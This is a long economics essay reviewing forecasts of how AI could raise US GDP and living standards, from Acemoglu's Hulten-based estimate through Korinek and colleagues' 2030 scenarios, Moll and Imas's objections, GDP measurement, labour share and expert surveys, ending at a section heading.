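Daron Acemoglu made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2024. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from a research centre that he co-directs, lists his inputs. AI can affect tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, and within ten years firms find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks, or 4.6 percent of GDP. On these tasks AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of the total cost, so the gain is

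0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

Total factor productivity is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.53 percent because he expected some later tasks to be harder for AI than those in the early experiments.

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem. When something becomes cheaper to produce, the whole economy gains roughly the percentage saving times that item's share of spending. If haircuts are 1 percent of spending and their cost falls by a tenth, the economy gains 0.1 percent. The theorem lets economists avoid modeling the rest of the economy, but it is exact only for small changes.

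Acemoglu's inputs also reflect the AI available at the time. The 20 percent came from ratings of what the language models of 2023 could help with. The 27 percent was the average from two experiments in which writers and customer service agents used early AI assistants. The 23 percent came from a study of where computer vision would be cheaper than human workers. These were sensible things to measure in 2024, but they provide little evidence about AI that can do a whole job alone.

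### The same formula with larger inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and estimated a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, ten times the earlier result. They assumed that AI can affect 60 percent of GDP instead of 20, that firms will use it for 50 percent of those tasks instead of 23, and that it saves 40 percent of labour costs instead of 27. They also used a slightly higher labour share of 57 percent. The difference is this large because the formula multiplies the inputs, none of which is more than three times its earlier value.

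Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by comparing AI with the productivity booms that followed electricity and computers. This comparison gave 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, more than the 0.68 points from the formula.

The OECD's economists changed mainly the first two inputs. In their slower case, AI affects about 35 percent of the economy and adoption is 23 percent, as in Acemoglu's estimate. In their faster case, AI works together with other software, so it affects about half the economy, and adoption reaches 40 percent. They assumed a saving of about 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's, but applied it to the full cost of a task instead of only the labour. Productivity grows by an extra 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Their higher figures, up to 1.3 points, are for output per worker, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

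Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, objects that the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel "effectively assume that AI will not get any better". Both cover a decade but hold AI's abilities where they were near the start. He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allowed for AGI. In Korinek and Suh's, GDP triples over 15 years, and in Epoch AI's model, world output has grown tenfold by 2034, when machines can do everything.

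This criticism is fair, and changing the inputs shows how much difference more capable AI could make. The last three rows of the table use Aghion and Bunel's labour share but set the other inputs far higher than any values they assumed.

| Case | Work AI affects | Share firms hand over | Saving per task | Gain after ten years | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
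| OECD, slower | 35% | 23% | 30% | 2.4% | 0.2 points |
| OECD, faster | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% | 0.7 points |
| Firms hand over everything AI affects | 60% | 100% | 40% | 14% | 1.3 points |
| The same, with an 80% saving | 60% | 100% | 80% | 27% | 2.4 points |
| Machines do all work for nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 4.6 points |

Better AI could therefore raise the estimate about 40-fold, from 0.7 to 27 percent, using the same method. A 27 percent gain would be very large by historical standards but far short of a tenfold rise in living standards.

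The method breaks down in the bottom row, though. If machines did all the work for free, human labour would no longer limit output, but the formula gives a gain of only 57 percent. The gain can never exceed labour's share of costs, because the formula weights every saving by what people spent on the task before AI. By contrast, in the simple bottleneck model with an elasticity of 0.5, free machines for 60 percent of tasks would multiply output by 6.25 if all the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks.

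The formula is a reasonable way to estimate a small change, but economists can't use it to rule out a large one, because no set of inputs would produce a tenfold rise.

### Three scenarios for 2030

A newer paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), keeps the multiplication but lets AI improve each year. Its single model can produce either small or very large effects. Anton Korinek's work with Suh produced one of the highest forecasts by an economist, while Charles Jones is the best-known advocate of the view that bottlenecks limit growth. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper in September.

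The model divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who include managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff, make up 62.4 percent of employment. In the model, AI can do or help with only these workers' tasks. Builders, cooks, drivers and other workers keep all their tasks because the model does not include robots.

The first-order gain in total factor productivity is

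labour share × m × d × a,

where m is the share of all human work that AI could affect, d is the share of that work for which people actually use it, and a is the gain on each task. The gain is in logarithms, so a value of 0.8 means that productivity on the task multiplies by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Unlike a percentage saving, a logarithmic gain has no upper limit, which avoids the problem in the table's bottom row.

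Korinek and colleagues then add effects that the older estimates leave out. In their model, AI does some tasks alone, which requires more capital, and investors supply it if returns rise. Displaced office workers look for other jobs, and some stay unemployed for a while. A richer economy also spends more on research. They account for bottlenecks by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

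Korinek and colleagues base their starting values on data but assume the values for 2030. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude suggest that AI could affect 14 percent of human work. According to the Census Bureau, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, but mostly for a few tasks, so Korinek and colleagues assume that people use it for 10 percent of the work it could affect. They therefore estimate that AI is involved in about 1.4 percent of all human work in mid-2026.

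| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

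The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimates, and the substantial one resembles the forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. Even the substantial scenario has faster growth in 2029 than the United States had at any point in the 1990s dot-com boom, when annual growth peaked at 4.7 percent. The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The middle column is in the middle only because they chose one set of inputs below it and another above it, so its position doesn't show that it is the most likely.

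### What the extreme scenario requires

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a figure of $44 trillion for the American economy in 2030. This figure comes from the extreme scenario, which uses the highest inputs in the paper, and the paper does not present it as a forecast. In that scenario, American GDP grows from about $29.2 trillion in 2024 to 149.3 percent of that level, or $43.6 trillion at 2024 prices. Without AI it would be about $32.9 trillion. In 2025 Clark suggested that AGI could plausibly produce growth of about 5 percent a year, according to a report from the research organisation RAND.

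The 15.4 percent growth rate is also logarithmic. In ordinary percentages it is 16.6 percent a year, which would multiply output by ten in 15 years. But the economy reaches that rate only at the end of the period. Between mid-2026 and January 2030, GDP grows by 40 percent in total, or about 10 percent a year.

Growth is so fast at the end because people are quickly handing over work to AI. By the paper's equations, the share of human work done with AI rises from about 17 to 30 percent in 2029 alone. If the same curves continued, it would rise by another 12 percentage points in 2030 but only 5 in 2032, because little cognitive work would be left to hand over. Without robots, this source of growth would fade within a few years.

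The extreme scenario also needs huge investment. Higher productivity accounts for only about 13 percentage points of the 32-point gain in GDP, and most of the rest comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. The model starts with about $3.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so the extra capital would cost about $65 trillion. Investors would have to provide it in three and a half years, on top of normal investment, at a rate of more than $18 trillion a year, or over half of current US yearly output.

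Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at past rates would supply. They argue that much of it would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. This is a good argument for a few trillion dollars of capital, but $65 trillion would require far more chip factories and power stations than anyone is building. Growth of 15 percent by 2030 therefore looks very unlikely, even if AI's abilities improve as fast as the scenario assumes. The capital needed for the same growth a few years later would be easier to supply.

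The paper may be too cautious about invention, which AI hardly speeds up in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, partly because research still needs physical work and partly because new ideas accumulate slowly. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research could speed up automation.

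### Assistive and autonomous AI

Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, looks at a longer period, 2025 to 2045, and asks how much depends on letting AI work alone. He compares two imaginary economies. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely, and companies can make as many copies of them as their computers can run.

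Both economies have the same kind of research equation, in which ideas get harder to find. They differ in the number of researchers, which can grow only as fast as the human population in Tool World but grows with computing power in Agent World.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Sytsma ran the model many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. On average, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster. Its growth averages 4 to 6 percent a year, which would multiply output by 2.2 to 3.2 over 20 years. Tool World grows 0.2 points faster than an economy without new AI, close to Acemoglu's result.

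The median difference in growth between Agent World and Tool World is only 2.6 percentage points a year, which would make Agent World about 1.7 times as large by 2045. The report's summary gives an average of about 3.6 times, because Agent World ends up thousands of times larger or more in a few simulations. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of the simulations, where the AI agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

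The results depend most on how much computing power it takes to run one AI agent and how much of its income the economy invests in computing. When AI agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, Agent World grows at least 25 points faster than Tool World by 2045, but smaller shares bring much smaller gains. A growth multiple of ten is therefore possible in this model but not typical.

Sytsma assumes that companies make AI safe and put it to work without large transition costs or restrictive laws, so he describes the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. His comparison is more useful for showing why companies and governments will be tempted to build autonomous AI than for predicting growth in the 2030s.

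### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas make the most direct argument against double-digit growth. They are very optimistic about the technology and write that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and have bet money on a related claim. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as "a much more reasonable baseline".

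The economists begin by asking people to think about income levels, because becoming twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot but takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. This helps prevent careless use of growth rates, but intuition about levels can also mislead. In 1991, few people in China would have guessed that they would be six times richer in 20 years.

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows explosive growth. They even get a short explosion from the Solow model, a textbook model of growth through investment, by letting machines replace workers. Their objection is that five assumptions must all hold for this to happen in practice:

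1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Double-digit growth requires fast automation, but it may not require machines in every job. Korinek and colleagues get 15 percent growth with AI involved in 30 percent of human work and no robots. The Epoch AI model that Potlogea and Ho describe also produces very fast growth well before full automation. In both cases, the share of work that machines do has to rise by several percentage points every year, much faster than any rise on record in the United States. Slow reorganisation and regulation threaten this assumption most.

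**Continued spending on automated work.** Growth slows if people spend most of their money on things machines can't fully produce, which is the bottleneck argument in terms of demand. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent even though the share of spending that goes to a typical automated task falls by about 28 percent as the task gets cheaper. This fall matters more as automation continues, so it is a stronger objection to 20 years of fast growth than to one year.

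**Buyers and investment.** It is hard to leave these out of an estimate, because firms won't keep making things that nobody buys. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on the same blog, gives the example of an island where people consume only fish and coconuts. The owners of the nets and ladders eat ten of each a day and want no more, while the workers spend all their wages. If machines take over fishing, the workers pick coconuts instead, and output rises.

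If machines pick the coconuts too, the workers have no wages and the owners already have all they want, so production falls to whatever the owners eat. This result depends on the owners wanting nothing else, never investing and paying no taxes to support the workers. None of these conditions fully holds for real owners, so a permanent collapse in demand seems unlikely.

A temporary shortage of demand is easier to imagine, because millions of people could lose their jobs before governments respond. Korinek and colleagues do not model this possibility. The investment half of the assumption is an even bigger obstacle in the short run, given the $65 trillion.

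**No destructive cyber incidents.** Attacks with AI could do enormous damage, but the damage would have to keep increasing to lower growth for long. If growth would otherwise be 15 percent, an attack that permanently destroyed 5 percent of output would cut growth to about 9 percent that year, but average annual growth over ten years would still be more than 14 percent. To hold growth down to 10 percent for a decade, the damage would have to increase every year until output was 36 percent lower than it would have been without the attacks.

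**Explosive technology growth.** Faster research would help, but several models produce double-digit growth without it. In the extreme scenario, for example, invention barely speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the ability to multiply AI workers and a burst of rapid automation as separate drivers of explosive growth. A review by Trammell and Korinek similarly distinguishes machines that "self-replicate", which usually raise growth, from machines that "self-improve", which raise it further. Moll and Imas's own example uses the textbook Solow model, which doesn't explain technical progress, so it suggests that a short explosion doesn't need automated research.

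### Whether all five are needed

Only two of the assumptions seem necessary for a few years of double-digit growth: that automation is fast, and that there are enough buyers and investment. The others affect how fast the economy would grow and for how long.

The odds depend heavily on how many assumptions must hold. If, for illustration, each had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold 17 percent of the time, while any given two would both hold 49 percent of the time. But the assumptions aren't independent, because AI that could control capable robots would speed up automation, reduce the amount of work that machines can't do, and help researchers run experiments.

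Moll and Imas could still be right that double-digit growth is unlikely, because it would require firms to hand over work to AI many times faster than they did to earlier technologies, and investors to spend sums unprecedented in peacetime. Their argument is strongest for the next five years and weakens towards the end of their 10-to-15-year period, because companies will by then have had time to build power stations and redesign jobs.

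Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent is a judgement, and they say they aren't making a forecast. It is close to the 5.4 percent in the substantial scenario and the 4 to 6 percent average in Agent World, but this agreement is weak evidence because the 5.4 percent follows from inputs that Korinek and colleagues chose as an illustration, and the Agent World average comes from random draws. At 4 to 5 percent a year, people would be 2.2 to 2.7 times as rich after 20 years.

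A tenfold rise in living standards within 20 years would take more than a few years of fast growth. Korinek and colleagues' equations can be used to make a rough estimate of how much AI could raise output by automating office work alone. If AI did every cognitive task at no cost and all the displaced workers found other jobs, GDP would be about 5.7 times what it would have been without AI. Together with 20 years of ordinary growth, that would make output per head about eight times today's level. To reach ten times, AI would also have to speed up invention or take over some of the physical work.

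## From output to living standards

If output per head rises tenfold, living standards could rise by more than that or by much less. GDP leaves out services people value but don't pay for, so it can understate the gain. GDP per head is also an average, which can rise enormously while most people's incomes hardly change.

### Free services

Suppose a family would have paid a lawyer $500 to write a will, but a chatbot now writes an equally good one for free. The family has its will and $500 to spend on something else. But GDP is $500 lower until the lawyer finds other paid work.

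A commenter on the blog post *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives a more extreme example, a cheap pill that adds 30 healthy years to people's lives. Sales of the pill would add little to GDP, and the health care industry would shrink so much that measured growth might turn negative.

One way to estimate the missing value is to ask people how much money they would need to give up a free service. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis applied this method to digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018). Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied it to chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would need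 $124.50.

Multiplying that by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Economists call this consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. The same calculation gave $116 billion for July 2025, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average valuation fell slightly.

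The estimated consumer surplus from AI is much larger than what consumers pay for it. Collis and Brynjolfsson's first estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), was $97 billion for 2024. The main AI companies earned about $7 billion from these tools in the United States that year.

The estimates are rough, partly because the offers were hypothetical. The true average may be higher, since 12 percent of users refused even $500. But nearly half of the users also use AI for work, so some of the value they report may be extra output that GDP already counts.

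Even if the estimate is right, the value that GDP misses is small compared with the growth that the high forecasts require. It rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of American GDP, whereas a tenfold rise in living standards in 20 years requires about 10 extra percentage points of growth every year. Free AI services would have to become far more valuable to make up for slow GDP growth.

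The gains are also very uneven. The typical user would accept about $11 a month to give up AI. If every user valued it at that amount, the total for March would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion.

### Why a hundredfold rise has no single size

GDP has a deeper problem when the economy changes a lot. Nobody can add haircuts to video calls directly, so statisticians calculate growth in real GDP by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending:

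g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …,

where s is a good's share of spending and g is the growth in its quantity. The shares change as prices change, and this can greatly affect the result.

Imagine an economy that produces only digital services and haircuts. Digital services become a hundred times cheaper, so people use 20 times as many, while haircuts stay the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 50 at $1 | 1,000 at $0.01 |
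| Haircuts | 50 at $1 | 50 at $1 |
| Total output at the old prices | $100 | $1,050 |
| Total output at the new prices | $50.50 | $60 |

Output has risen 10.5-fold measured at the old prices, but only 1.2-fold at the new ones. American statisticians avoid choosing between the two by updating the prices every year and linking the yearly changes, a method called chain-weighting. If the price falls steadily and people respond steadily, chain-weighted output rises about 2.6-fold.

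That answer measures well-being correctly if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of their income on each good, however rich they are. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that otherwise there is no correct answer. In practice, these shares do change with income. The rich, for instance, spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor.

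New goods make this worse. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before, and music too. But as they get used to plentiful food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, so measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

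Measured growth can also depend on the order in which new products arrive. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined two American histories that begin and end with identical economies, but in one the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Measured growth over the whole period could differ between them, which is why he says that "real GDP is not a quantity". He also imagined an economy in which people consume only horses. A hundred times as many horses would raise GDP a hundredfold, but no number of horses would give people the life of a middle-class American today.

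A hundredfold rise in output could therefore mean a hundred times as much of what people already have, or a much smaller increase in existing goods along with new ones that people value far more. Trammell thinks we should often prefer a future with slower measured growth. GDP is still a good guide when comparing countries today or one year with the next, so this ambiguity matters less for a doubling of output than for a hundredfold rise.

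Trammell's middle estimate is that measured growth will peak at about ten times its present rate, though he considers far higher and far lower peaks possible. He also finds it entirely plausible that slow adoption and regulation will hold growth back a lot for two or three decades, which would cover the full 10 to 20 years of the high forecasts.

### Average income and typical income

In a hypothetical economy, ten households each earn $60,000 a year from work. One of them also owns all the companies and buildings, which bring in another $400,000. The average income is $100,000, but the median, the income of the household in the middle, is $60,000.

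Now suppose total income rises tenfold, but the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls from 60 percent to 12 percent. Each household earns $120,000 from work and the owner receives another $8.8 million. Average income has risen tenfold to $1 million, while median income has only doubled.

If the same proportion of people work, average pay multiplies by

M × (new labour share ÷ old labour share),

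where M is the growth multiple for output.

| Labour share afterwards, starting from 60% | Average pay if output rises 10x | Average pay if output rises 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10x | 100x |
| 45% | 7.5x | 75x |
| 12% | 2x | 20x |
| 6% | no change | 10x |
| 0.6% | falls 90% | no change |

Workers could therefore lose a large part of their share of income and still become much richer, if output does rise tenfold. They are in more danger early on, when their share has fallen but output hasn't grown much. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and GDP ends up about a third higher than it would have been without AI. These changes nearly cancel out for workers, who as a group earn only 0.5 percent more than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher.

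Office workers and professionals together earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI, because there are fewer of these jobs and they pay less. Wages in other occupations, such as building and nursing care, are 34 percent higher.

Wages also depend on how quickly investors supply new machines, since workers who do the remaining tasks are more valuable when they have more machines. In the same scenario, the average wage is 10 percent higher than without AI. If investors are much slower to provide capital, it is 9 percent lower, and if they provide any amount at today's rate of return, it is 30 percent higher.

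Korinek and Suh find a similar race between automation and investment over a longer period. When machines take 20 years to learn every task, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. When machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. Wages fall to about 64 percent below their starting level and stay there while output grows 18 percent a year. By the time output had risen tenfold, workers would receive about 2 percent of it.

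No amount of saving prevents this collapse once machines can do everything. Wages recover if some tasks stay too hard to automate. In a scenario where a burst of automation is followed by slower progress, they start rising again after about nine years. They can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, or if AI speeds up invention as well as production.

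American workers' share of income is already at a record low. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that this could be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a record low on a separate official measure. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 60 percent that Korinek and colleagues start from, because economists define the labour share in several ways.

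The decline in labour's share of income is weak evidence about AI because most of it happened earlier. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Barr, a Federal Reserve official, as saying the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began falling in 2001. Harry Holzer, a labour economist interviewed by Fortune (2026), blames automation, globalisation and weaker unions. Fortune reports an estimate that the decline costs the average American worker $12,000 a year, assuming the economy would have grown just as much if workers had kept their old share.

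### Universal high income

Musk's answer to the loss of wages is that "we won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income", as he told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). He said AI would be an equaliser because everyone would have access to it.

Free access to an AI doctor or tutor would raise people's living standards, but it wouldn't give them money for rent. If machines did all the work, most people would need an income from either government payments or part-ownership of the machines.

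A tenfold rise in output would make generous payments affordable. American GDP per head is about $90,000, so paying that amount to every adult and child would take all of today's output. In an economy ten times as large, it would take 10 percent, slightly more than the share the United States now spends on Social Security and Medicare, its main programmes for older people. But in the extreme scenario, the economy is only 40 percent larger than today's by 2030, and the same payments would take about 70 percent of output. If wages collapse before most of the growth arrives, people will need a universal high income before governments can afford it.

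A smaller programme could cover the transition. Korinek and colleagues calculate that, in the extreme scenario, transfers of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate office workers and professionals and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off than without AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026) that growth this fast would give governments options unimaginable today, and that "policymakers should get ready to spend".

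Governments would first have to collect the money. Most American federal tax revenue comes from people's pay, so as wages shrank, the government would need to tax profits and capital much more heavily. Owners might then move their capital abroad. Korinek and colleagues find no precedent for transfers this large in response to technological change. When many American workers lost their jobs to Chinese imports, the people who gained from cheaper goods mostly didn't compensate them. Anthropic (2026) describes sharing the gains as the central challenge, ahead of producing growth, but that is true only if the growth happens.

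Giving people shares in the machines would reduce the need for taxes later. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to about $21,000, the 64 percent drop in Korinek and Suh's model. At the 8.3 percent return on capital in the extreme scenario, replacing the lost income would take about $465,000 of investments, more than most American families own. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, where capital earns about 40 percent a year, it would take less than $100,000. Spreading ownership would therefore cost least under full automation, when people would need it most, but they would have to be given the capital before their wages fell.

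If output rose tenfold, living standards would at first rise by less, even if everyone shared the gains equally. In Korinek and Suh's model of a fast-growing economy, people save so much that they consume only 44 percent of output, compared with about 80 percent now, so consumption would rise only 5.5-fold.

### Who would buy ten times as much

Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, objects that explosive growth would require massive increases in consumption of food, energy, housing and everything else. But people can become ten times richer without eating ten times as much. Americans became nearly 17 times richer between 1870 and 2014, and they spent much of the extra income on better versions of old goods and on new goods such as cars, antibiotics and air travel.

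A harder problem is who would buy the output if wages fell. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that Korinek and colleagues leave this question out. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to more job losses.

But every dollar of output is also income for somebody, and owners of capital can spend or invest their income. Demand falls short only if they try to save more than firms want to invest. In the extreme scenario, extra income from capital reaches roughly $11 trillion a year by 2030, but the extra machines and data centres would cost more than $18 trillion a year. During such a boom, the economy would be more likely to run short of savings than of buyers. Demand could fall short once the boom ended, if most income still went to people who already had nearly everything they wanted.

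### What stays scarce

Some things would remain scarce no matter how much machines produced. Only a few people can live beside a particular beach, and only a tenth can be in the richest tenth. If everyone's income rises tenfold, people can bid ten times as much for the same houses, and most of that increase will go into higher prices.

Trammell also lists historical artefacts, fast travel routes and the human touch. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently limit GDP before GDP's growth rate has risen more than tenfold. If people always spent a third of their money on things whose supply can't grow, output of everything else would have to increase about 32-fold for real GDP to rise tenfold.

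Other people's time is scarce in a different way, because its price depends on wages. People with similar incomes can't afford much of each other's time, however rich they all become, as in Shulman's example of the human nanny. But if wages fell far enough and profits rose far enough, owners of machines could hire many teachers, cooks and carers.

The best reply to doubts about demand is that people would pay enormous sums for health, longer life and free time. Someone whose output per hour rises tenfold could work half as many hours and still consume five times as much. GDP would rise fivefold, but that figure would leave out the value of the extra free time.

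Richer people also have more reason to pay for longer lives, because another healthy year gives them more time to enjoy what they have, while another car adds little if they already own several. Trammell says in the interview that countries have generally spent a growing share of their income on medicine as they became richer, although that share has fallen slightly in the United States in recent years. Demand for effective treatments against ageing could therefore be almost unlimited, but trials and approval now take about ten years, so people would have to wait for the treatments.

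## Surveys, wagers, interest rates and growth so far

Models of AI and growth depend on inputs their makers choose, so they can't settle how likely fast growth is. Surveys, wagers and bond prices give some idea of what people expect, and official statistics show whether growth has changed yet.

### What the experts forecast

The most careful survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 co-authors, several of them at the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited finished it.

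The median forecast for American GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 was about 2.5 percent a year in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent over the medium run and 1.7 percent over the long run.

Karger and his co-authors also asked what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. In their rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent.

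The table shows median forecasts for yearly growth in 2045 to 2049, with the multiple each rate would produce if it lasted 20 years. For the last column, respondents named a rate that they thought growth had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding in the rapid scenario.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI advances rapidly | High-end forecast if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.6x) | 3.5% (2.0x) | 7.0% (3.9x) |
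| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.6x) | 4.0% (2.2x) | 7.0% (3.9x) |
| General public | 2.8% (1.7x) | 4.5% (2.4x) | 7.1% (3.9x) |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% (1.8x) | 5.3% (2.8x) | 9.3% (5.9x) |

These multiples are for total GDP, so output per head would rise a little less if the population grew. Even the highest figure is well short of a tenfold rise, although some individual AI experts forecast growth above 10 percent. The survey asked only about growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so its forecasts could miss a boom that began and ended between those periods.

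### Whether such a small response makes sense

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth seems very little for an economy in which machines can do most jobs. The respondents had reasons for caution, including slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages. The scenario also describes what AI can do, not what firms use it for. It requires only that AI cost no more than a human worker, so a firm that switched would save almost nothing at first.

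The simple bottleneck model gives a rough idea of how slow adoption would have to be. Growth is roughly x/(1 − e), where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year and e is the elasticity. If e is 0.3, growth of 2.0 percent requires an x of 1.4 percent, and growth of 3.5 percent requires only about 2.5 percent. At 2.5 percent a year, machines would need about 28 years to take over half the tasks that people still do.

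The economists' forecast is therefore coherent if firms adopt AI about as slowly as factories adopted electric motors. That is possible, but it seems slow for machines that can already do the work and keep getting cheaper. Their employment forecast also implies modest automation. They expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and they attribute only about half of that decline to AI.

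Some respondents may have found the scenario hard to take seriously. People who give something a one-in-seven chance may not have thought through all its consequences, or may have imagined a weaker version of it.

Karger and his co-authors found that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it will arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes their estimate that differences between the scenarios account for 5.2 percent of the variation in forecasts. This contradicts Cunningham, who attributes most of the disagreement to expectations about AI's abilities.

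An Anthropic survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), gives Cunningham some support. It found that 91 percent of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to differ more about AI's abilities than about how those abilities would affect jobs. The survey compared AI company staff with the public, though, and economists may have quite different views about growth.

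Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to raise the 14 percent chance of the rapid scenario, but even if the economists became certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

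### Later surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute still regularly surveys a panel of experts about AI. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a survey in which about 80 percent of respondents in each group thought the world would change little by the end of 2030. The survey didn't ask for GDP forecasts, and its result is consistent with either ordinary growth or a boom that starts in the 2030s.

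Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that respondents in another wave of the panel expected rapid AI progress to double GDP growth in advanced economies and add ten years to life expectancy. Many doubted that people would be more satisfied with their lives. If growth doubled from 2 to 4 percent a year, output would multiply by 2.2 in 20 years, about what superforecasters had expected in the earlier study.

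Surveys that don't specify the size of the gain can sound more optimistic than they are. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports a Financial Times poll of 94 economists, 54 percent of whom expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. It also cites World Bank figures showing that world productivity growth slowed from 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s to about 0.8 percent in the 2020s. An economist could reasonably call a return to 1.4 percent "significant", but growth at that rate would fall far short of a tenfold rise in living standards within 20 years.

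### Moll's wager

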